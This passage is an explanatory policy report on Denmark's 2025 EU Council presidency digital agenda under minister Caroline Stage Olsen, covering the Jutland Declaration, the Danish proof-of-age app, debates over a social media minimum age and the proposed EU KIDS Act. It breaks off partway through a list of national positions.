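# Caroline Stage Olsen's digital agenda for Denmark's 2025 EU Council presidency

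## What the presidency could do and what the minister set out to do

Denmark held the presidency of the Council of the European Union from 1 July to 31 December 2025. Ministers from the 27 national governments negotiate and adopt EU law in the Council, and the member state holding the six-month presidency chairs most of its meetings. This gives that state's government a good deal of influence over procedure but very little over which laws the EU takes up. Caroline Stage Olsen, then Denmark's Minister for Digital Affairs, led the presidency's work on digital policy. Her two priorities were protecting minors online and digital competitiveness, by which she meant lighter rules for business and more European investment in technology.

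### How the EU makes law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts proposals for laws. The Council and the European Parliament each examine and amend them, and a proposal becomes law only if both adopt the same text. According to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*, the Council or the Parliament may ask the Commission for a proposal, but the Commission can refuse as long as it explains why. A minister who wants a new digital law therefore has to persuade the Commission first.

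A working party of national experts in the Council goes through each proposal, a committee of ambassadors (Coreper) takes up the more political points, and ministers settle what remains. Most decisions need a qualified majority, meaning 55% of the member states (15 of 27) representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The country holding the presidency gets no extra vote. If the Council and the Parliament disagree, their negotiators meet the Commission in talks known as trilogues, where the presidency bargains for the Council.

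The presidency's own powers are procedural. It draws up the agenda for each meeting and, when talks stall, may draft a compromise on one clause or a whole text. But under the rules in the Council of the EU's presidency handbook (2018), it must include any agenda item that another government or the Commission requests in time. The Council's website describes the presidency as neutral by definition, an "honest broker" that may not favour its own preferences.

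Political scientists have long asked whether presidencies are neutral in practice. A scholarly review, *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union*, points out that member states have over the years given the chair powers that a holder could use for its own ends. *What is the Presidency of the Council of the EU*, from the Irish research institute IIEA, describes the chair's influence as mainly over the pace of negotiations and the making of compromises. Neutrality is easiest to apply when 27 governments disagree about a proposed text. It constrains a presidency much less in choosing what ministers discuss, and Denmark made full use of that freedom.

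### What ministers can agree, and whom it binds

The presidency hosts informal ministerial meetings in its own country and pays for them. Guidelines approved by EU leaders in 1999 and reproduced in the handbook allow at most five such meetings per presidency and rule out formal conclusions or decisions. The Jutland Declaration on protecting minors online, which most EU governments signed at an informal meeting in October 2025, is therefore a non-binding political statement by its signatories, not an act of the Council.

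Council conclusions carry more weight because ministers adopt them at a formal meeting in the name of the Council, but they are not legally binding. According to the Council of the EU's *Conclusions and resolutions of the Council*, their main practical use is to record a common position and to invite others, often the Commission, to act.

A negotiating position, which the Council calls a "general approach", concerns a legislative proposal. It shows the Parliament where the governments stand and gives the presidency a position to defend in trilogues. The Council must still adopt its formal position later, and only a law that both institutions have adopted creates duties for platforms, AI developers or national authorities.

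### The minister and her colleagues

Stage Olsen belongs to the Moderates, the party of foreign minister Lars Løkke Rasmussen. She became digital minister on 29 August 2024 without a seat in parliament. She had previously sat on Copenhagen's city council, worked in government affairs at British American Tobacco for six years and served as the Moderates' head of politics, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Caroline Stage Olsen*. She went on maternity leave soon after the presidency ended, and Christina Egelund, the minister for higher education and science, stood in for her from 20 January 2026. Stage Olsen won her first seat in parliament that March, according to B.T.'s *Tidligere moderat minister vender tilbage fra barselsorlov* (2026).

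Her time as minister ended on 3 June 2026, when a new government merged her ministry into the one for education and research. Computerworld's *Caroline Stage kritiserer ministeriesammenlægning* (2026) reports that she called the merger a mistake and said that digitalisation was "not a niche area". Egelund, who took over the enlarged ministry, rejected the criticism, according to the same article. By November she was her party's spokesperson on defence and culture, according to B.T.'s *Tidligere minister for Moderaterne bliver forsvarsordfører* (2026). She therefore had no role in much of what happened to her agenda in 2026.

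Other ministers handled several of the presidency's digital files. The European Parliament's *Danish Presidency debriefs EP committees on priorities* (2025) shows the justice minister, Peter Hummelgaard, in charge of the proposed regulation on child sexual abuse, and the culture minister, Jakob Engel-Schmidt, advocating action on deepfakes and an update of copyright rules to deal with AI. Torsten Schack Pedersen, the minister for resilience and preparedness, was responsible for cybersecurity.

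The Council of the EU's *List of participants* (2025) also lists Schack Pedersen as Denmark's minister at the formal meeting of telecommunications ministers on 5 December 2025, where ministers adopted the conclusions on digital competitiveness. Stage Olsen had done preparatory work for the meeting's digital business, but her official diary has no entry for that day.

### The two laws in question

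The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets the duties of online intermediaries, such as hosting companies, marketplaces and social networks. Very large platforms have the heaviest duties and must assess the risks their services create and act to reduce them. Under Article 28, a platform that minors can use must give them a high level of privacy, safety and security, and may not show them advertising based on profiling. The article sets no minimum age and does not require platforms to collect extra personal data to check whether a user is a minor. The Commission enforces the law against the largest platforms and shares the rest of the work with national authorities. Ministers in the Council can call for tougher enforcement, but they cannot open a case or impose a fine.

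The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It bans a few uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring. Systems for sensitive purposes, like sorting job applications or judging creditworthiness, count as high-risk, and their makers must meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to disclosure rules, and developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. The law entered into force in August 2024 but applies in stages. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025, while most of the high-risk rules were at the time due in August 2026. Because these dates are part of the law, postponing any of them requires an amending law, which the Commission must propose and both the Council and the Parliament must approve.

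### The Danish programme and the Commission's timetable

Each presidency publishes a programme for its six months. In the Danish EU Presidency's *A strong Europe in a changing world* (2025), most of the digital promises stand in the chapter on telecommunications. Denmark undertook to:

- focus on enforcing existing rules, and on future legislation, to protect children and young people from harmful content, addictive algorithms, excessive screen use and the harvesting of their data;
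- propose Council conclusions on digital competitiveness, as a follow-up to the Commission's strategies on AI and data;
- follow up on the Commission's package to simplify digital rules, in particular those on cybersecurity and data protection;
- begin negotiations on the European Business Wallet, a digital tool meant to make it simpler for companies and authorities to exchange data;
- be ready to start negotiations on the Digital Networks Act, which would update and simplify EU telecoms law;
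- be ready to start negotiations on a revised Cybersecurity Act, with a stronger mandate for the EU's cybersecurity agency and faster certification schemes.

The chapter does not mention age verification or a minimum age for social media, the two ideas the presidency's digital work later became best known for. It also does not mention delaying the AI Act.

The list uses cautious verbs such as "begin" and "be ready" because a presidency does not know when, or whether, the Commission will publish its proposals. Council conclusions need only the agreement of the governments, not a Commission proposal, so they were the one item on which Denmark could promise a finished document and expect to deliver it.

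Everything else came late for Denmark. The Council of the EU's *Outcomes of discussions during the informal meeting of Telecommunications Ministers* (2025) shows that ministers were still waiting for the simplification package when they met informally at Horsens in October. The Commission published the package on 19 November 2025, including the Digital Omnibus (its proposals to amend several digital laws at once), the Business Wallet and the data strategy. That left Denmark six weeks. Under the Council's rules, a proposal normally cannot go on its agenda for decision until eight weeks after the Commission submits it, so that national parliaments have time to react. Unless they declared the matter urgent, ministers could not have taken a position on the package before the middle of January, after Cyprus had taken over the presidency.

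The result for the Business Wallet was modest. The Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 5 December 2025* (2025) lists it under "any other business", as information from the presidency, and items under that heading lead to neither a discussion nor a decision. The governments agreed on their negotiating position in the following half-year, under the Cypriot presidency.

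The Commission did not propose the Digital Networks Act during Denmark's term. On the eve of the December meeting, the heads of Europe's telecoms companies were still pressing for an ambitious law, according to *Telecom CEOs meet in support of an ambitious Digital Networks Act* (2025), a statement from their trade association, Connect Europe. The Commission put the act forward in January 2026, together with the cybersecurity revision that the Danish programme had expected as part of the digital package. Denmark had kept its promise to be ready but held no negotiations on either text. The Cypriot deputy minister reports progress on both in the Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 9 June 2026* (2026).

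These cannot fairly be counted as the minister's failures or achievements, since she could influence the timetable only by talking to the people who controlled it. Her official diary, the Digitaliseringsministeriet's *Åbenhedsordning* (2026), lists three meetings in 2025 with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for digital policy, in May, November and December. In May she also met Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for consumer protection.

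### The hearing of 15 July 2025

Early in a presidency, its ministers present their plans to the committees of the European Parliament and take questions. Stage Olsen appeared before the committee on the internal market and consumer protection on 15 July. According to Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of EU Council determined to regulate minors' access*, she told members that her first priority was digital competitiveness, because the EU was "falling behind in the global race", and her second was the protection of minors online.

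She was more specific about minors than the programme had been, calling for firm enforcement of the DSA, new rules on age verification and action against addictive design. According to *Denmark seeks stronger platform rules to protect minors online*, a Euronews report (Kroet, 2025), Stage Olsen hoped that discussions around the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law the Commission was preparing, would produce a stronger framework that could make age verification tools mandatory. The Commission had published guidelines on protecting minors under the DSA only the day before, covering addictive design and cyberbullying among other things, but she evidently thought that guidance under the existing law was not enough.

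On competitiveness, she called for more investment and less red tape, and supported postponing parts of the AI Act to give companies, especially smaller ones, more time to comply. Her government was supposed to be neutral, but the Commission had not yet proposed a delay, so there was no text to which that neutrality applied. Committee members asked about loopholes in digital policy and about the Digital Fairness Act.

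The next day she repeated the two priorities to the committee on industry, research and energy, where she also spoke of investment in a "more sovereign Europe" and of a new competitiveness fund. Members asked more pointed questions there. Some wanted Europe to depend less on foreign technology companies, and others asked what the DSA meant for free speech and privacy. Those last concerns apply directly to age verification, because a platform cannot check the ages of its young users without also checking the ages of adults.

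Stage Olsen told the internal market committee that she aimed to set "a clear, political ambition" for EU policy in the years ahead, but she did not promise to deliver a law. She announced two steps that a presidency controls: a joint declaration for ministers to sign at their informal meeting in October, and a follow-up workshop in Brussels before the end of the year.

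## Age verification and the Jutland Declaration

Stage Olsen's most concrete demand for protecting minors was that social media platforms verify their users' ages. The EDPB (2025), the board of Europe's data protection authorities, uses "age assurance" as the umbrella term for methods of determining a user's age. Age verification, the strictest of these methods, relies on an identity document or another verified source and gives a high degree of certainty. With self-declaration, users type in a date of birth or click a button to confirm that they are old enough. Stalla-Bourdillon explains in *The Commission's approach to age assurance* that age estimation produces a likely age or age range from indirect evidence, such as a photo of the user's face, typing patterns or browsing behaviour.

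In its July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors under the DSA, the European Commission rejected self-declaration as inaccurate and too easy to get around. It considers age verification proportionate for high risks such as pornography, gambling and the sale of alcohol, for services whose own terms require users to be 18, and wherever EU or national law sets a minimum age. Age estimation can be enough for medium risks, or where a platform has itself chosen a minimum age below 18. In one of the Commission's hypothetical examples, a social network for users aged 13 and over uses software that estimates age to within two years, so it lets in many children who are too young and turns away many who are old enough. Estimation may also involve more personal data than a check against an identity document.

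### How the Danish proof of age works

Denmark built age verification into a national digital wallet, a phone app that holds official documents. The Danish Agency for Digital Government renamed the app AltID in December 2025 and launched it in June 2026. The agency's draft technical guide, *Implementing age verification with Danish Digital Identity Wallet (DKTB)* (2025), describes how an online age check works. Life in Denmark, an official guide for residents, covers the set-up.

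1. The user installs the app and logs in with MitID, Denmark's national electronic ID. The agency retrieves the user's details from the civil register.
2. The agency issues a proof of age to the phone. It consists of true-or-false statements: for a 15-year-old, "over 13" and "over 15" are true, while "over 16" and "over 18" are false. The agency signs the proof digitally so that nobody can alter it unnoticed.
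3. A website that has to check an age sends the app a request for a particular threshold, through a link or a QR code.
4. The app shows the user the request, and the user decides whether to accept it.
5. The app sends the website the requested statement, the agency's signature and a second signature made with a key that belongs to that proof. The website checks both signatures and admits or refuses the user.

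The website receives no name, birth date or identity number. But it can request several age thresholds at once, and a user who is over 16 but not over 18 must be 16 or 17. How much the check reveals depends partly on what the website requests and what the user accepts.

Websites could also track users if the app presented the same signed proof everywhere, because two sites could compare their records and recognise the same visitor. The agency therefore issues each user a batch of proofs, and the app uses each proof only once. When the batch runs out, the user automatically gets new ones, as the Danish Ministry of Digital Affairs (2025) told the Danish parliament in an answer signed by Stage Olsen. The proofs expire, and the agency did not expect to need a way of revoking them, since a person who has turned 18 remains over 18.

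According to *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026), batches of single-use proofs stop websites from linking a user's visits but do not provide "issuer unlinkability". An issuer that kept a record of its proofs could, in principle, recognise one that a website handed back and work out who had used it. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, prevents this by letting the app demonstrate that it holds a valid credential without handing over the credential itself. Stage Olsen told parliament that Denmark would adopt the method once the Commission judged it ready for use. At the launch, Biometric Update's *Denmark launches AltID digital wallet for proof of age, identity* described the app as using it.

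The Danish solution follows the Commission's blueprint, which provides technical specifications and open-source software that governments or companies can use to build age verification apps. The Commission intended the blueprint as a bridge to the EU Digital Identity Wallet, which every member state must offer by the end of 2026. Denmark put its proof of age straight into its national wallet, using the blueprint's rules for exchanging proofs. The Commission presented the blueprint as a way to prove that a user is over 18, with lower ages possible in countries that can certify them. Denmark included the lower thresholds that a minimum age for social media would require.

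The Commission declared its own app technically ready in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU says its age verification app is ready* (2026). Zero-knowledge proofs did not yet work on iPhones, so iPhone users would get batches of single-use proofs instead, Biometric Update's *Breaking down the European Commission’s white label age verification app* reported. In August the Commission made zero-knowledge proofs the mandatory mechanism, with the simpler method as a fallback, according to its *EU Age Verification Blueprint*. By then, Denmark was one of seven countries piloting the technology.

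### The campaign before Horsens

On 9 May 2025, before the presidency began, Stage Olsen told the news service MLex that the EU needed to regulate age verification on social media because the platforms were not acting (Brandstätter, 2025, *Age-verification regulation at EU level is needed, Danish minister Stage says*).

On 27 June she and other ministers published a joint article on Euronews, *Protecting children online* (Pröll, Fuchs and colleagues, 2025). Its heading refers to 21 ministers from 13 member states, although its author list has 22 names. The article asked for private accounts by default, recommendations that follow children's explicit choices, and protection from being added to group chats without consent. "Above all", it called for mandatory age verification on all social networks. The Commission was then finishing its DSA guidelines, and the ministers urged it to use them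 to make verification a strict requirement.

The Commission released the guidelines and the blueprint on 14 July, with Stage Olsen at Virkkunen's side. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the protection of minors online*, Virkkunen named Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Spain as the first countries to take up the blueprint. She also said that "we mandate age verification for high-risk scenarios", which overstated the guidelines' legal force. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on the protection of minors* (2025), the guidelines are voluntary, and following them does not guarantee compliance with the DSA. But the Commission uses them to assess whether a platform complies, so ignoring them is risky.

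The ministers wanted verification on every social network, but under the guidelines a platform must first assess its own risks, unless a law already sets a minimum age. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, thought even this went too far. EDRi's *Age verification gains traction* points out that, according to the Commission's own summary, responses to its consultation leaned against age assurance. The final guidelines still endorsed verification in more situations than the draft had, including where governments set a national minimum age for social media.

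### The meeting at Horsens

Stage Olsen chaired the informal meeting of telecommunications ministers at Horsens on 9 and 10 October 2025. Virkkunen attended, as did representatives of Norway, Iceland and Switzerland. Some governments sent someone other than the minister named under the declaration. Thomas Jarzombek represented Germany, according to Table.Media's *Age limits* (2025), but the declaration lists the German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, and family minister, Karin Prien.

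Ministers held two debates on minors. An official from the Agency for Digital Government presented the Danish solution before the debate on age verification. The Council of the EU records that the vast majority of ministers thought voluntary measures were not enough to keep children away from harmful content. They agreed that national solutions should use the same standards and work together, ideally through electronic identity systems or the Commission's blueprint. Several insisted that no solution should endanger privacy or personal data. The ministers also discussed a minimum age for social media.

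The other debate covered parental controls, how well current protections work and possible new EU measures. Ministers broadly agreed that parental controls should be stronger and existing law better implemented. They also wanted an assessment of the risks AI poses to children, and some proposals included binding rules with sanctions for platforms that break them.

Twenty-five of the 27 EU member states signed the Jutland Declaration, as did Norway and Iceland. Belgium and Estonia refused, Estonia because it preferred digital education to bans. France appears in the list of signatories without a named minister. Switzerland attended the meeting but did not sign.

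### What the signatories asked for

In the central sentence of the Danish EU Presidency's *The Jutland Declaration* (2025), the signatories call for mandatory age checks that work and protect users' privacy, both on social media and on other online services "that pose a significant risk to minors". It is unclear whether the condition about significant risk also applies to social media. If it does, the signatories asked for less than the June article, which called for verification on all social networks.

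The sentence also does not specify who should impose the requirement. The Danish Ministry of Digital Affairs' *European ministers support Danish declaration on better protection of children online* (2025) describes the declaration as highlighting the need for a "clear European legal requirement", a phrase that does not appear in the declaration. On new legislation, the signatories agreed only on a need to "explore whether further measures are required" to complement the DSA. The ministry's summary was closer to Stage Olsen's position than to the text she had persuaded 27 governments to accept.

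The other requests cover a wide range:

- **Addictive design.** The signatories want action on infinite scrolling, automatic playback, "streaks" that reward daily use, notifications that play on the fear of missing out, and dark patterns, which are interfaces that manipulate users' choices.
- **Games.** They want better regulation of certain loot boxes (purchases whose contents the player learns only afterwards), small in-game payments, digital coins and games in which players can pay to win.
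- **Parental controls.** Smartphones could come with free control software switched on by default, as long as platforms do not shift their own responsibility onto parents.
- **Young people.** Minors should take part in designing and evaluating the measures meant to protect them.

The signatories also favoured regularly assessing whether such policies fairly balance safety, digital inclusion and fundamental rights. They supported the Commission's planned expert panel and said that assessments of a digital majority age could be useful.

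### The case for age checks

The declaration's case for mandatory verification has four premises: minors are suffering harm online, the DSA does not cover every service responsible, age checks are normal offline, and technology can check age without a loss of privacy.

As evidence of harm, the signatories cite a World Health Organization (WHO) figure showing that problematic social media use among adolescents rose from 7% in 2018 to 11% in 2022. *A focus on adolescent social media use and gaming in Europe* (Boniel-Nissim, Marino and colleagues, 2024), the source of the figure, reports on a large international school survey of pupils aged 11, 13 and 15. The pupils answered yes or no to nine questions about addiction-like symptoms, and those who answered yes to at least six counted as problematic users.

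The figure is evidence that more adolescents reported such symptoms, but it cannot show that social media damaged their mental health. Unhappy teenagers may turn to social media more, and the pandemic fell between the two survey rounds. The survey also does not follow the same children over time. *Mental health profiles of Finnish adolescents*, which uses the Finnish data from both years, describes the data as two separate samples.

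The share varies widely between countries. In 2022 it was 22% in Romania and 5% in the Netherlands. Since 2018 it had not changed in Finland or Norway, and it had fallen among boys in Spain. Boniel-Nissim and colleagues call the overall rise "slight", while WHO's press release *Teens, screens and mental health* (2024) calls it "sharp". The researchers also cite earlier research in which heavy users without problematic symptoms had the most support from friends and classmates.

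Stronger evidence comes from *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, which draws on annual surveys of 1,195 young people in Melbourne. Those who spent more than two hours a day on social media were more likely to report high depressive symptoms a year later than those who spent less than one. The difference was about six cases per 100, and the estimated risks were greatest at ages 12 and 13. Because the use came before the symptoms, this is closer to evidence of cause, although some unmeasured difference between the groups could still explain part of it. The findings give some support to protecting younger adolescents in particular. But the study measured hours of use, which an age check does not limit for those who pass it.

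The signatories are right that the DSA covers only intermediary services. This is a good reason for new rules on, say, a studio that sells loot boxes in its own game, but not for new rules on social media, which the DSA already covers. Around the time of the Horsens meeting, the Commission was using the DSA to ask Snapchat how it kept out children under 13, as The Express Tribune reported. A better argument for legislation is that Article 28 does not explicitly require age verification, and the guidelines that recommend it for some services are voluntary.

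The comparison with offline age checks is weaker than it looks. Shops ask for proof of age because the law bans selling alcohol or tobacco to children, but no EU law set a minimum age for social media, and whether to set one was in dispute. EDRi's *Why age verification misses the mark and puts everyone at risk* uses cycling as a comparison instead. Cycling can also be dangerous, but governments make roads safer and teach children the rules without setting a minimum age. Websites that verify age also have to ask every user for proof, whereas a shop assistant can see that a customer is 50.

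The Danish system shows that a website can check a user's age without learning who the user is. That answers much of the privacy concern about any single check, but not about the number of checks. Tech Policy Press' *Europe’s Age Verification Push Raises Privacy Issues Beyond Data Confidentiality* warns that the easier it becomes to request proofs, the more often people will have to provide them. The Danish design makes requests easy because the EU profile it follows lets websites request a proof of age without registering first.

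Even if all four premises were true, verification would protect children only if it also kept a good number of them out, or at least away from the riskiest features. The European Commission's *EU Age Verification Solution* concedes that users may get around the checks, for instance by using a VPN to disguise their location. The Commission responds that shops also sometimes sell alcohol to minors, and nobody concludes that the age limit is worthless. That is reasonable, but the declaration contains no evidence on how much an imperfect barrier helps.

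### Belgium's refusal

According to Stieffatre in *In its Jutland Declaration, Danish Presidency of EU Council*, Belgium had publicly said it would sign the declaration. The government of Flanders, the country's Dutch-speaking region, then vetoed the signature. The federal minister, Vanessa Matz, called the veto regrettable and said she had spent weeks trying to secure Belgium's agreement to sign.

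The Flemish media minister, Cieltje Van Achter, considered the measures "disproportionate", according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium declines to sign EU declaration on online child protection*. She argued that protecting minors should not require everyone to use an identification tool such as Itsme, a Belgian identity app, to open YouTube or Instagram. She also thought such a fundamental change needed a wider public debate first.

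The Danish model meets only part of this objection. Users do not identify themselves to Instagram, but they must still do so to the state to obtain the proof. In 2026 the Flemish government planned to make platforms on a list of "harmful social media" verify that users are at least 13, according to Belga's *Flanders introduces minimum age of 13 for “harmful social media”*. The plan is hard to reconcile with Van Achter's earlier position, because the checks would apply to older users too.

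### The critics and the minister's replies

Digital rights groups object to the risk of surveillance, and EDRi also argues that age verification would shut out people without identity documents, a modern smartphone or the necessary digital skills. AltID, for example, requires MitID and a Danish identity number, according to Identity Week's *Denmark launches official digital identity wallet AltID*. In its guidelines, the Commission tells platforms to offer more than one method so that people aren't excluded. Stalla-Bourdillon doubts that this will work, since every alternative must meet the same demanding standards.

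EDRi also fears that governments will extend the checks to other material, such as information about abortion. Its main complaint is that age limits leave harmful design in place, so young people encounter the same addictive features as soon as they reach the minimum age.

Stage Olsen answered privacy concerns mainly with technical measures, starting with single-use proofs and moving to zero-knowledge proofs when they were ready. She had no comparable answer to concerns that age checks would exclude people or spread to other services. She and her critics were closer on harmful design than the argument over verification suggests, since the declaration contains much of what EDRi wants from platforms. They disagreed about whether age checks should be added to safer design or safer design would make most of them unnecessary.

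The industry's objections concerned who should be responsible for age checks, whose rules should apply, and when to regulate. In 2024 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had proposed that app stores notify parents when an underage child wants to download an app, which would give Apple and Google much of the task. DOT Europe, a trade association whose members include Meta, Snap and TikTok, criticised the growing patchwork of national rules, according to ZwillGen's *EU’s Age Verification App*. If anything, that complaint supports the common EU approach that Stage Olsen favoured. In *Digital Ministers Informal Council* (2025), the trade body Video Games Europe called it premature to recommend regulation before the consultation on the Digital Fairness Act had finished.

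Stage Olsen had little patience with the lobbying. In July 2025 she called the platforms "the biggest companies in the world" and said "I think they will manage to find a solution" (Kroet, *Tech giants can easily check age of child users, says Danish minister*). This is a convincing answer on cost for Meta or TikTok, but less so for the smaller services that a broad reading of the declaration would also cover, though these could use the Commission's free software. That software also puts pressure on the large platforms. In *When Regulators Build the Age Verification App*, the law firm King & Spalding expects that companies which decline to use the Commission's tool will have to show that their own methods are as accurate and as private.

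## A minimum age for social media

In 2025 the EU had no legal age limit for social media, so age checks had no limit to enforce. A digital majority age would have set one, below which children could not use social media or could use it only under certain conditions. It would also have advanced Stage Olsen's demand for age verification, which the Commission's guidelines already endorsed for services with a legal minimum age.

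### What the age rules mean for a 14-year-old

Two existing age rules are easy to confuse with a digital majority age. One comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). When a service relies on consent to process a child's data, a parent must give that consent if the child is below a set age, which ranges from 13 to 16 depending on the country, according to Eurochild (2026), a network of children's rights groups. The rule does not bar anyone from a service.

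The other is the minimum age of 13 that Instagram, Facebook and most of their rivals set in their own terms of use. Platforms have not enforced it well. In April 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the DSA by doing too little about under-13s on Instagram and Facebook, according to Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*

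Suppose a 14-year-old wants an Instagram account, which Instagram's terms allow. If her country's age of data consent is 13 or 14, she can agree to the use of her data herself. If it is 15 or 16, a parent has to agree before she can join. Under a digital majority age of 15 without exceptions, she could not have an account even if her parents approved. The Danish age verification app would show Instagram that she is over 13 but not over 15, and the rule in force would determine whether she could have an account.

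### The debate at Horsens

According to the Council of the EU, the vast majority of ministers at Horsens wanted a legally binding minimum age for social media. They suggested ages from 14 to 16. Most preferred a single European limit, which would be easier for platforms and governments to implement, but some wanted each country to decide.

Agence Europe's *EU27 agree on principle of protecting minors online but not on method* describes a less settled debate, with suggested ages from 12 to 16 and no clear majority for any. The most critical governments cited freedom of expression, young people's access to information and parents' responsibility. Some also doubted that the EU had a legal basis for a ban. The Council's account came from the Danish presidency, which wanted a limit, so it may overstate how firm the support was.

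Stage Olsen favoured a minimum age of 15 but was open to leaving countries some flexibility, even at the risk of different rules across Europe. She said she wanted legislation because "guidelines can change from one day to the next".

The Jutland Declaration is much more cautious than either account of the debate. Its signatories wrote only that "assessments" of a digital majority age could be useful. The difference is partly due to timing. Stieffatre reports in *Thorny issue of "digital majority" at heart of informal meeting* that officials had an almost final text by 26 September, two weeks before the ministers met.

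The rest is probably because supporting "a minimum age" in a debate commits a minister to less than signing a declaration does. A minister can support the general idea while having a particular age in mind. Spain, for example, was preparing to raise its age for joining a social network without parental consent from 14 to 16. These governments agreed that children should start later, but not on how much later or who should decide, so a declaration that named an age or gave the decision to the EU would have required some of them to give way.

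### Denmark's own limit

Earlier in the week of the Horsens meeting, the Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, told parliament that her government planned to ban "several social networks" for children under 15. Stieffatre reported that she did not specify which ones. In November 2025 the government announced that it had agreed with a majority of the parties in parliament on a minimum age of 15, with parents able to let some children start at 13. Stage Olsen, the minister responsible, was therefore promoting the same age limit at home and in Europe.

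A political agreement of this kind still needs legislation. By the time EU ministers debated the subject on 20 November 2026, Stage Olsen had left office and Denmark was asking to set its own minimum age until an EU law took effect, according to Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Länder haben Bedenken zum Kids Act*. Denmark's request suggests that its limit was not yet in force.

Governments have to notify the Commission of planned rules for online services before adopting them, and the Commission was now postponing national age limits by 12 months so that they would not overlap with its own proposal. Austria's law had to wait until July 2027, a delay its government said it very much regretted. Greece still expected its law to take effect in January, and France was waiting for a decision in mid-December.

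### Estonia's objection

Estonia, which had refused to sign the declaration, is the only member state that has consistently opposed an age limit. Its culture minister, Heidy Purga, told the November 2026 meeting that children are clever enough to get round one. A ban could then give parents a false sense of security, and it could cut some children off from the only place where they find support and understanding. Estonia's alternative is to enforce existing data protection law and teach digital skills. Properly enforcing the parental consent rule would affect many of the same children but leave the decision to their parents.

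Carola van Rijnsoever, speaking for the Netherlands, accepted that an age limit restricts freedom but thought it necessary as long as social media was unsafe for children. Other governments argued that it is unreasonable to expect parents to manage their children's social media use in detail. That is a fair reply to the part of Estonia's case that relies on parents, but it does not address the prediction that children will evade the limit, which depends on evidence.

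The best early test of a minimum age is Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which took effect in December 2025 and was the first in the world, according to Euronews (2026). In August 2026 Australia's online safety regulator found that teenagers had relatively easy ways around the ban, as LaCasse reports in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*. Estonia seems to have been right about this. But the finding does not show how many children use these workarounds, or whether those who stay off social media are better off. Australian platforms are also not allowed to insist on government identification, so a European system based on signed proofs of age could be harder to fool. There is no comparable test of Estonia's alternative.

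### From the expert panel to the EU KIDS Act

The declaration's signatories supported a panel of experts that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had announced in September 2025. The panel examined the advantages and disadvantages of age limits, along with safer design, education and support for parents, according to the Slovenian communications regulator, AKOS. In its July 2026 report, the panel recommended that children under 13 should not have unsupervised access to social media or AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner. According to MLex's *Under-13s shouldn’t be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says* (2026), the panel also called for effective age verification and for requiring companies to show that their services are safe for minors.

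The Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. In the European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, the main rule is that children under 15 may not open their own accounts on certain social networks and video-sharing platforms, with one age for the whole EU. The proposal has three tiers:

| Age | Access to the social networks and video platforms covered |
|---|---|
| Under 13 | No account. Parents may allow controlled access to some video services suitable for young children. |
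| 13 and 14 | A "mini account" that a parent sets up and supervises, with restricted features and contacts and at most an hour of use a day. |
| 15 to 17 | An account of their own without parental permission, with protective settings until they turn 18. |

Smalley (2026) reports in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* that the hour-a-day cap comes from the Commission's press release. Some headlines give the minimum age as 13 and others as 15 because the tiers bar children under 13 from having any account and those under 15 from having their own. The 14-year-old in the earlier example could join Instagram only through a parent.

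The published proposal for the EU Kids Act does not ban minors from using AI chatbots, although some press coverage wrongly suggested it would. Under Article 14, children under 13 may use chatbots and AI companions if their parents enable and control access (Galissaire, 2026, *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*). TechSpot's *The European Union wants to ban chatbots and online games for kids* described a draft that would also have barred under-15s from these services, and Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s* that the law would "switch off AI chatbots for minors".

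Article 14 mostly regulates how companies design these systems. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, sets out the main duties. Providers must avoid simulating personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, a chatbot may not use what a minor told it in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Providers must assess the risks before launch and, unless they are small firms, keep monitoring them afterwards. A chatbot built into a social network or game may not switch on automatically.

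Roeingh mainly criticises the proposal for not making clear where ordinary attachment ends and dependency begins. A lonely teenager may find a chatbot useful because it is comforting. Galissaire asks why a 12-year-old may use an AI companion with parental supervision but may not have a social media account on the same terms. Parents who underestimate their children's AI use are not well placed to supervise it. In a YouGov survey of 970 French children and 1,138 parents that Galissaire cites, 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds reported using general-purpose AI at least weekly, while parents' answers suggested only 26%.

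Other parts of the proposal would turn recommendations from the DSA guidelines into binding duties. For example, social media and video platforms could not use endless feeds or rewards for posting to encourage compulsive use by minors. These protections would apply until a company has established that a user is over 18, so adults would have to go through age checks to avoid them. National authorities and the Commission would enforce the rules mainly through the DSA's structures, and through the AI Act's for chatbots. LaCasse reports that fines could reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, and that the Commission would have to finish investigations within 90 days.

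CCIA Europe, a technology industry group, warned that collecting identity credentials and data linking children to their parents would create an attractive target for criminals. The data could be sensitive. According to *Irland will Sperrstunde im Netz einführen* (Meineck, 2026), adults would have to prove digitally that they have custody of the child before setting up a mini account, and no system for doing so exists yet. The Danish proof of age does not solve this problem.

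### Where the negotiations stand

The KIDS Act is still a proposal, and in early December 2026 neither the Council nor the Parliament had adopted a position on it. The public could comment until 26 November. Ministers for education, youth, culture and sport held their debate on 20 November, and Stroebele Romero's account of it shows wide support for the aims and for an age limit, but much less agreement on how the limit should work:

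- Denmark and Poland wanted a limit of 15 without exceptions, and Slovenia also supported 15 while criticising mini accounts.
- Germany wanted a limit of 13 and praised the Commission's tiers.
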